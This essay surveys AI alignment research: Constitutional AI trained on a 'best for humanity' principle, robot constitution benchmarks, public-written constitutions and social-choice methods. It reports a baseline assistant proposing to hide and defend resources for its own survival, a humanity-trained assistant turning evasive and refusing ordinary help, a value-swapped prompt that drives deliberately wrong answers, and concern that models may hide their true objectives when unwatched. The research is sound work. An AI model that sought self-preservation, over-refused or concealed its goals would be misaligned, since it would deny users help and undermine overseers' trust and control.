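A planner that scores only health and income ignores the noise of lorries outside residents' bedrooms, because quiet isn't on its list. Its designers could replace the list with an instruction to do what is best for humanity, and rely on the planner to work out that people need sleep. Until recently, no machine could have followed that instruction. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into robots because the laws "are in English". Language models can apply rules written in English, and Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has trained models on little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity.

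### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, replaces much of the human rating in RLHF with ratings by another model. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model uses it to compare answers. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, divide the process into five steps:

1. The researchers collect questions that might draw out the behaviour they want to change. They can write these themselves or generate them with a language model.
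2. A language model produces two answers to each question.
3. A second model, the feedback model, receives the question, both answers and a principle, laid out as a multiple-choice test. The researchers record the probability it gives to each answer.
4. They train a preference model on these probabilities. It gives any answer a score, as the reward model does in RLHF.
5. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce answers that score highly.

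One question, for example, is what the AI would do if other people might take away something essential for its survival. Suppose one answer is to hide the thing and defend it by force, while the other rules out deception and harm. If the feedback model gives the second answer a probability of 73 per cent, training pushes that answer's score about 1 point above the other's, as in the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. A wide gap here means that the feedback model was confident, whereas in RLHF it means that people chose one answer consistently. The feedback model's confidence may have little to do with how much is at stake for anyone.

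### One principle in nine wordings

Kundu and colleagues describe their principle as roughly "do what's best for humanity". They wrote nine versions and drew one at random for each comparison, because earlier work had found that mixing principles made the preference model more robust. Two versions ask which answer someone who loved humanity or cared only about human welfare would prefer. The other seven ask about the AI's apparent motives or about danger to humanity, such as which answer is "less existentially risky for the human race", wording that would not help a planner choose between a library and a bus service.

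The questions were also more about AI than about human welfare. The researchers started with 44 hand-written questions about five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. A language model then generated 97,706 questions about these and similar traits. The feedback model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and no extra training in ethics. It had to interpret the principle using a few worked examples in its prompt and what it had learned from ordinary text.

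Kundu and colleagues compared the resulting preference model with one trained on principles written for the five traits. The model trained on the general principle did nearly as well on some of nine tests of related traits. It did worst on insistence on having an identity, where it favoured the safer answer only about 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because that trait has little obvious connection with humanity's good. It was better at recognising ordinary harmful answers than a preference model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. That test used 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful.

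The preference models ranged from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, and the general principle reliably discouraged the AI traits only in the largest. Smaller models were already fairly good at recognising ordinary harm, which people discuss much more often than an AI's wish to keep its options open.

### Training assistants on the principle

The researchers next used reinforcement learning to train three assistants, each with 175 billion parameters. The table shows how crowdworkers, who did not know in advance what anyone would ask, compared the assistants' answers in conversations.

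| Assistant | What its preference model learned from | Crowdworkers' comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity only | 97,706 AI comparisons under the humanity principle | As harmless as the ordinary version after 250 steps of training, but increasingly unhelpful |
| Humanity plus helpfulness | The same comparisons, plus 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness | As helpful as the ordinary version and nearly as harmless |
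| Ordinary Constitutional AI | 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness and 97,706 AI comparisons under principles about harm | The standard for comparison |

Both humanity-trained assistants also expressed much less desire for things like power and survival than the ordinary assistant or a model trained only on human ratings of helpfulness. When asked about protecting something it needed to survive, the ordinary assistant typically suggested hiding it, building defences and making alliances. The assistant trained on humanity plus helpfulness ruled out deceptive or harmful actions taken only to survive.

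The comparison with human feedback is weaker evidence than it looks. Kundu and colleagues chose the 65 test questions because the model trained on human feedback had repeatedly answered them badly. They also scored the answers with their own trait-trained preference model, so the scores don't measure how much better people would have found the answers.

After about 250 steps, the humanity-only assistant became evasive. When asked about its survival, it typically recommended consulting trusted human experts and offered to help with simpler things. Crowdworkers were instructed to mark down evasive answers when both options were harmless, so its harmlessness rating eventually fell. An automated measure of harm rated it the least harmful of the three, but that measure did not penalise evasion, so an assistant could score well by declining to help.

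### Human preferences in the experiment

The humanity-only assistant had learned from human preferences before this training began. All three assistants started from the same model, which Anthropic had trained for 250 steps on human ratings of helpfulness. A smaller model trained in a similar way produced the answers that the feedback model compared. The most successful humanity-trained assistant then learned from equal numbers of human and AI comparisons.

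So the experiment doesn't show that a general instruction can replace preference data. It does suggest that an assistant can be useful without knowing individual users' preferences, since the researchers pooled the crowdworkers' ratings and had no profiles of future users. But the pooled ratings would still give too little weight to strong preferences, as the prescription example showed, and the humanity principle doesn't correct that.

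The tests also don't measure collective welfare. Crowdworkers judged how helpful and harmless the answers were, and other tests counted how often the models claimed to want things. Kundu and colleagues don't assume that the models have desires, and study only what the models tend to write. No one measured whether the people who used these assistants ended up healthier, richer or happier.

One set of tests included questions on which people's values differ. When asked whether "we should welcome immigrants" was something they would say, both humanity-trained assistants avoided taking sides. The one also trained for helpfulness said that people should decide such issues. If the town asked it to choose between the library, the pool and the late bus, it might therefore leave the choice to the residents. That would be a sensible answer, but the town would still need to find out what the residents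 wanted.

### Where the idea of "best" comes from

The feedback model learned to predict text written by a very large number of people. People write about losing their jobs, caring for their parents and lying awake because of traffic, so a model can learn that these things matter without learning what any identified person values. This population-level knowledge includes some information about how strongly people feel, as when a woman writes that noise has ruined her health. The choices between two answers used in RLHF often lack that information.

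But nobody designed this body of text as a survey. Suppose 300 residents want a library and write ten posts each about it, while 700 want a late bus and write one post each. Then 81 per cent of the posts support the library, even though 70 per cent of the residents want the bus. A model that learned what was best for the town from these posts could easily get it wrong, and collecting more posts in the same proportions wouldn't help.

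Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that their approach leaves AI systems to interpret what is good for humanity. They expect the interpretation to vary with culture, language and historical period, in ways researchers can't yet trace through the training data. They also don't know whether the principle reduces discrimination or perpetuates it. These concessions are serious because the main attraction of a single principle is that nobody has to write down the details.

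Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this problem with how judges interpret law. He argues that a model given a principle as general as "good for humanity" may favour the views that appear most often in its training data, and that people may not discover this until the system is in use. A single model making every comparison could be more consistent than many human raters, but Caputo points out that people read the same principle differently, and some of those readings may be lost when one model does all the judging.

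The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a rule's words have a core of clear meaning surrounded by uncertain cases. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly keeps out lorries, but its wording may not settle whether a child's scooter is allowed. Similarly, an instruction to do what is "best for humanity" clearly supports vaccinating people against a deadly disease, but it doesn't determine whether a town should build a library or run a late bus.

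The principle doesn't specify a social welfare function. In the earlier example, the library was the better choice under utilitarianism and the bus was better under maximin, and supporters of either rule could claim to be doing what was best for everyone. A model that recommends one of the projects is in effect choosing between these rules, whether or not its designers know which one it has chosen.

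Caputo sees some promise in supplementing principles with decided cases. Researchers at the University of Washington asked legal experts which details would change their view of an AI's answer, such as whether the people involved were children. They used those details to generate new cases and asked members of the public to judge the AI's answers. When Caputo wrote, nobody had trained a language model this way. The town could similarly give its planner a set of past budgets and the reasons for them. This would make "best" much more definite, but the planner would inherit any unfairness in those decisions.

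### Robot constitutions

More detailed principles should leave less to the model's interpretation. Two studies from 2025, both mainly from Google DeepMind, tested this with constitutions for robots. They put the rules in an existing model's prompt instead of training a new model, so they measured how well a model applies a principle rather than what it learns from one.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) generated dilemmas from science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*. Three people labelled possible actions as desirable or undesirable. The researchers then gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a constitution and asked whether each action violated it. They repeated the test after telling the model to swap good and bad, to see how far the written rules could make up for a compromised model. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the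 human labels.

| Constitution | Rules | Normal prompt | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Best for humanity" | 1 | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 3 | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Longer version from Anthropic | 9 | 91.0% | 76.7% |
| Longest generated constitution | 128 | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Under the normal prompt, the single rule did as well as the nine-rule version and almost as well as a constitution the length of a short novel. This test had only 189 actions, so the gap between the single rule and the longest constitution is about one action. The improvement over no constitution is harder to interpret, because in that case the researchers asked a vaguer question, whether the action was desirable.

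The swapped prompt made a much bigger difference. A rule like "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing whatever a model treats as good. "Do what is best for humanity" contains almost no information about what to do, so it offers little protection if somebody has tampered with the model's idea of good. That is a reason to give long constitutions to robots that could injure someone, even if a short one is enough in ordinary use.

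The other robot study used safety questions based on injury reports from US hospitals. One question was whether somebody slicing carrots on a mandoline should forget to use the guard. Sermanet and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched human labels 89.7 per cent of the time without a constitution, 91.1 per cent with the single rule, and 94.7 per cent with the best generated constitution. Only 163 instructions had human labels, so the single rule produced about two more matches than no constitution.

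On the full set of robot-safety tests, the three-word instruction "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent under the normal prompt, almost the same as Anthropic's nine rules. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that such results may reflect the model's existing agreement with people more than the constitution's wording. That seems right, and it fits Kundu and colleagues' experiment, in which the principle worked on the AI traits only when the model was large enough to interpret it.

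We can learn little from either study about choices like the town's. The science-fiction figures include only actions on which all the labellers agreed, and hardly anyone thinks a robot should launch nuclear missiles to protect the planet. Leaving out disagreements is reasonable for a test of basic safety, but a system might need to know more about people's preferences precisely when they disagree. Sermanet and colleagues also warn that a goal such as maximising the benefit to humanity could harm individuals unnecessarily. For instance, a planner might decide that the town would gain from a clinic on the site of somebody's house.

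### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic has not reduced Claude's constitution to a single sentence. According to Caputo, the 2023 version drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic has also experimented with a constitution drafted with the public.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic wants Claude to benefit the people it works with and, through that work, the wider world, which includes caring about people outside the conversation. Anthropic compares Claude to a building contractor, who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect everybody else.

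Anthropic wants Claude to give individual users much more than generic benefits. Claude should consider what a person is asking for, why she is asking, and the unstated standards she expects an answer to meet. It should also care about her long-term well-being and respect her right to make her own decisions. If she asks for help with a letter to her landlord, for example, a good answer depends on whether she hopes to stay in the flat or wants her deposit back.

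This is knowledge about individuals, although an assistant can often get it from the conversation without keeping a profile. The company that tested the single principle has therefore not relied on it alone. An assistant that gives advice answers each person separately, and its advice loses much of its value if it ignores what that person is trying to do.

### Understanding values and acting on them

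Many older arguments about AI risk, such as Yudkowsky's story about the dangerous wish, emphasised how hard it would be to specify human values. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened these arguments. GPT-4 could judge many outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person and explain its judgements in words that people could check. Designers might therefore use such a model's judgements to specify which outcomes another system should treat as good.

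Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected a usable specification of human values to be difficult to obtain, and that language models now came close to providing one. He did not claim that they had expected AI never to understand those values. Kundu and colleagues' method puts Barnett's idea into practice on a small scale by turning the feedback model's judgements into scores that change how another model behaves.

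The reply is that a model can understand what is best for humanity without being motivated to do it, the distinction Yudkowsky drew in his 2024 note. A con artist may understand his victims very well, and that understanding makes him more dangerous.

The science-fiction study is relevant to this dispute, though less directly than its conclusions suggest. Sermanet and colleagues discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In the standard illustration, a machine told to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. Gemini's answer was that this would be wrong, and the researchers couldn't change that answer by modifying the story. They take this as evidence against the thesis, and argue that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misunderstand its instructions so badly.

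That is good evidence about misunderstanding, but the thesis is about which goals an intelligent system could have. When they gave Gemini no constitution and told it to swap good and bad, it matched the human labels only 23.3 per cent of the time. Random guesses would match about half the time, so Gemini must have used its knowledge of the right answers to be wrong that often. A prompt is not the same as a motive, but this result shows that the same understanding can support opposite behaviour.

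Barnett's argument is strongest for ordinary choices that people can check, and much less secure when a system searches hard for whatever scores best. The humanity-only assistant is a mild example. Its preference model had recognised harmful answers well, but further training against that model made the assistant evasive. The motivation was not obviously at fault. The preference model could judge ordinary answers well, but its scores left out part of what people wanted.

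Kundu and colleagues also warn that a model trained on a general principle may look reliably harmless but still fail in unexpected ways. They leave open whether removing the outward signs of dangerous traits makes a system safer, since a more capable model might learn to distinguish the objectives it states from the ones it pursues. The reply to Barnett is convincing on this point. A model's good answers about humanity's interests suggest that it understands them, but they are weak evidence of how it would act if it had real power and nobody was checking.

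## Rules people can accept in place of summed preferences

A planner told to do what is best for a town must still decide whether one resident's large loss matters more than small gains to many others. Residents disagree about that, and probably always will. But they might agree that the planner must not demolish anyone's home, and that every neighbourhood should have at least one bus an hour. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a system serving many people should follow rules like these instead of maximising the total satisfaction of their preferences.

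### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a broad case for this view. They reject four assumptions, and say that most approaches to alignment make at least two of them:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, so designers should build and judge AI systems by that standard.
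- Aligning a system with one person means having it satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
- Aligning a system with many people means having it satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

The first assumption fails because people make systematic mistakes. For example, they choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A system that infers preferences from behaviour therefore needs a theory of people's mistakes. Behaviour alone can't supply one, because the same choices would also fit a person who always picked what she liked least.

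The second assumption is that people can rank all their options. Suppose a resident can't say whether she would rather have a library or a late bus, and adding a café to the library doesn't settle it. If the library and the bus had equal utility for her, she would prefer the library with the café to the bus, so no set of numbers describes her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this isn't irrational. A system that assigned her numbers anyway would be deciding for her how the options compare.

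Preferences also change, which is a problem for the third assumption. People learn, take up new ways of life, and adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system that tries to satisfy whatever a person wants now might steer her towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

Developers can also add up the wrong thing when they combine many people's answers. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but also think that writers should be able to forbid it. Similarly, the people who rate answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than say what they want for themselves. If most of them fail to notice that a remark demeans a minority, a system trained on their average judgement will treat the remark as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful evidence about what matters, but that a system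 should not treat them as its goal.

### One system for everybody

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a single powerful system built to estimate everyone's preferences and maximise their sum would face an intractable calculation. For some problems of planning under uncertainty, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the best plan, and markets can sometimes reach good results with exponentially less computation. This objection has limited force, because such a system could do a great deal of good with a plan well short of the best.

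Their political objection is more serious. AI developers depend on investors and answer to governments, so those who could realistically build such a system have little incentive to make it impartial. The system would also concentrate immense power, and its makers' values would probably prevail over everyone else's.

A company that refused to build an impartial planner might also refuse to follow burdensome rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that well-designed rules can leave every party better off than conflict would. Self-interested companies could therefore have a reason to accept such rules even if they didn't care about maximising humanity's welfare.

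### Standards that fit a job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good personal assistant should acknowledge uncertainty about what its user wants and not claim to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better. It should respect her deeper values as well as her immediate requests, and refuse to help her hurt others.

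Such an assistant still has to learn about its user. Systems that serve the public can avoid more of this learning. For example, a system that schedules buses could follow a short list of rules about noise, fares and night services without learning how each resident ranks every possible timetable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw partly on Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that we should be able to justify a rule to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. On the copyright question, contractualism might give writers a veto, no matter how many readers wanted the stories. People can accept such a rule without agreeing on how to rank every outcome.

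People who can't agree can sometimes use separate systems. One resident can have a blunt assistant while her neighbour has a gentle one. But a town that can afford only one of a library, a pool and a late bus can't give every resident their choice. Rules can exclude some plans and set how the town decides, but they don't necessarily determine which project it should fund.

### Gabriel's search for fair principles

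Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about morality. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else by argument, so building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles.

People might already support the same principles for different reasons. Some believe in human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid acts such as violence, so they could stop a planner from harming residents without helping it decide what to build. Rights to education or health care would give more guidance but have less support.

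Gabriel cites a 2019 comparison of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but disagreed substantially about what those principles meant. Private companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and regions including Africa and Central Asia were under-represented.

Gabriel also asks which principles people would choose for AI in Rawls's thought experiment, without knowing who they would turn out to be. They would probably want AI to be safe, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. In a strong version, AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

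This method is attractive because it requires no data about any particular person's preferences, but it can support opposite conclusions. Harsanyi imagined a similar choice in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that we should give everyone's utility equal weight. In the earlier example of the three residents, Harsanyi's chooser would pick the library, which has the higher average utility. A more cautious chooser would pick the bus, to avoid ending up as the resident who gains little from the library.

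Finally, people could choose principles by voting and public debate. This would give the principles a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't, because people would have endorsed them. But Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. A vote in one of those societies might have approved those injustices.

### Rules have losers too

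People who favour adding up welfare can reply that rules also create winners and losers. Suppose residents block a road to stop lorries using it at night. Drivers lose work, and the protests keep everybody awake. Either of two possible rules would be better for everyone than the dispute.

| Rule | Gain to each of 90 residents | Gain to each of 10 drivers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lorries after 11 p.m. | 3 | 1 | 280 |
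| Lorries all night at low speed | 1 | 6 | 150 |

Everyone gains from either rule, so the town can't choose between them on mutual benefit alone. Adding up the gains favours the ban. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another method, which gives all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. Each driver would lose 5 if the town chose the ban over the speed limit, while each resident would lose 2 from the opposite choice, so this method favours the speed limit.

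Both methods require the town to compare a driver's loss with a resident's. A vote would avoid the comparison, but the town couldn't tell whether it had chosen the better rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that we can sometimes make such comparisons. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, the illness should count for more than the inconvenience. They insist only that these comparisons need a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide.

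Someone who favours adding up welfare can also accept rules as the best way to increase it. A town might forbid its planner from taking homes because planners with that power make mistakes and abuse it, which lowers welfare in the long run. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a system uses from the standard for judging its results. They grant that someone might justify negotiated rules by their consequences, but they doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking consequences.

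This reply answers most of their practical objections, but not the objection that it would be wrong to take one resident's home even if doing so raised total welfare in the long run.

### Choosing how to choose

Replacing preferences with principles doesn't remove the problem of combining people's views. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that somebody still has to decide who contributes to an AI system's constitution and how to combine what they say. One of its examples has 23 voters, who could be residents ranking the town's three projects.

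| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Library | Pool | Bus |
| 4 | Library | Bus | Pool |
| 9 | Pool | Bus | Library |
| 4 | Bus | Library | Pool |
| 2 | Bus | Pool | Library |

The Borda count gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. The bus wins with 25 points, against 24 for the pool and 20 for the library. Under instant run-off voting, the bus drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and the library then beats the pool 12 to 11.

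A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options in pairs. The library beats the pool by 12 to 11, the pool beats the bus by 13 to 10, and the bus beats the library by 15 to 8. Because these results form a cycle, the method discards the narrowest one, and the pool wins. All 23 residents could accept voting as fair, but whoever chose the voting method would still determine the result.

Conitzer and colleagues use voting theory to identify better methods for combining people's ratings. Suppose 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent of first choices. Chatbots often produce nearly identical answers, so a good method shouldn't be sensitive to duplicates. The Borda count, which standard RLHF resembles,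 is very sensitive to them.

Some methods also discourage exaggeration. If three people honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first person can pull the average down to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. With the median, nobody can gain by lying if they care only about bringing the result closer to their own honest rating.

The methods of social choice theory work for judgements about rules as well as for preferences about outcomes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as the voters, with each principle ranking a system's possible answers. So a town could reject the idea of maximising preferences and still need social choice theory to decide which rules to adopt.

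### Asking people what they accept

To find rules that people would accept, a system's designers must ask people or predict their answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, although the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicate, offensive, unclear and irrelevant ones.

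The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two groups of people with similar opinions. They then estimated the share of each group that agreed with each statement, and multiplied the two shares. They did this because picking the most popular statements could have let a large group outvote a small one. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. A statement that 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller group support has 77 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 75 per cent of each group supports has slightly less support overall, but scores 0.56.

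The statements that entered the constitution scored at least about 0.72, so roughly 72 per cent or more of each group had to agree. Caputo describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is fair in that some people still have to live with principles they voted against, though the threshold was much higher than a simple majority. The threshold protected only the groups that the method detected, so twenty wheelchair users spread across both groups could still have been outvoted in each.

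About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic wrote. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The models performed almost equally well on language and mathematics, and raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes.

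It also reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. If so, a model that follows rules the public chose may be less likely to express the public's views.

This is good evidence that people can agree on how a chatbot should behave. It is weaker evidence that they can agree on harder choices, because almost nobody has to give anything up to accept a rule such as being respectful. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they had no direct measure of how well it followed any of them.

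OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study that asked people about specific answers instead of general rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

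That figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion, because the language model had already learned from data about human preferences. Where people disagreed with the Model Spec, researchers and an automated system proposed changes to it. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether they accepted the final proposals.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, is designed to help people reach agreement. Small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system used these predictions to choose a draft, then revised it after the members criticised it. Across experiments involving 5,734 people,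 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards. However, supporting a carefully worded statement commits people to much less than accepting a rule that disadvantages them.

These methods need far less information than tailoring benefits to each person. A thousand people can help write rules for millions, and their answers can be anonymous. But Huang and colleagues had to link each participant's votes to find the opinion groups, and the Habermas Machine had to predict what each member of a group would think. Even 85 per cent support doesn't show that nobody could reasonably reject a rule, because the other 15 per cent may have good reasons to reject it.

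Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could sometimes follow rules that people would hypothetically agree to, which would avoid a great deal of negotiation. But a system would have to predict which rules people would accept and why, so it would still need to learn their values, as they apply to rules instead of outcomes.

### Recording reasons as well as rankings

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that aligning an AI system with its operator isn't enough if the operator's own goals are distorted. For example, a user of a social media platform may want real friendships, but the platform records how often she logs in and investors see only the revenue, so some of what she cared about is lost at each step. They want AI systems and institutions to work from a richer record of what people value.

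A list of preferences loses information in the same way. If a man puts his career before his friends, the list shows the same ranking whether he is ambitious or under pressure from his family. Principles written in ordinary language preserve more of the meaning but can be too vague to apply reliably. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

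They propose "thick models of value", which would also represent why people value something and how it relates to their other values. Such models should distinguish values from addictions and passing fads, represent things that people value together, such as trust in a community, and help a system apply old values to new situations. Suppose residents rank the late bus first because they want the hospital's night cleaners to get home safely. The ranking alone doesn't include that reason. A planner that knew it might suggest a shared taxi, which would cost less and leave money for the library.

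This would make a system more useful, but it would require knowing more about people than preference learning requires. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. Somebody would also have to decide which of a person's wishes express her values and which are only habits or the result of pressure. A system that made this decision could conclude that it knew better than she did what was good for her.

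### Benefits that people refuse

Paternalism means overriding a person's wishes for her own good. Suppose a 40-year-old Jehovah's Witness is bleeding heavily after an accident. A blood transfusion would almost certainly give her decades of healthy life. She understands this but refuses because her religion forbids it.

On one view, the transfusion would serve her interests. On an objective-list theory, more years of health and friendship would be good for her whatever she believes, and a hedonist would expect those years to contain much more pleasure than pain. One advantage Gabriel sees in aligning AI with people's interests, instead of their preferences, is that such a system wouldn't help them harm themselves.

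The opposing view is that the transfusion would not benefit her. She has the relevant facts and still doesn't want it, so most desire theories would count it as a loss. On a hybrid theory, it might not benefit her either, because she may feel for the rest of her life that she has betrayed her faith. Some people accept that she would be better off with the transfusion but think giving it would be wrong. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which says that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal assistant would likewise help her make an informed choice and then leave the decision to her.

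Respecting her refusal seems right if she is an adult who understands the choice. Her refusal is certain, but whether the transfusion would benefit her is not, because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. The case for respecting a refusal is much weaker if the refusal rests on a mistake. If she refused only because she thought the hospital didn't test its blood, the system should correct her and ask again.

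If a patient arrived at a hospital unconscious and unidentified, doctors would be right to give her a transfusion if she needed one, since almost anyone in her position would want it. They would be wrong to do so if they found a signed card in her bag refusing transfusions. They would need only this one fact about her, not a full account of her values. A system can therefore provide generic benefits without learning most of what individuals want, as long as each person has a reliable way to refuse.

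Letting each person refuse works for a transfusion because other patients can still have theirs. It doesn't work for a street lamp that shines into one resident's bedroom, because she can't refuse the light without leaving her neighbours in the dark. The town needs a rule for deciding when her objection is serious enough to move the lamp, and somebody has to ask her how badly she sleeps in order to apply it.
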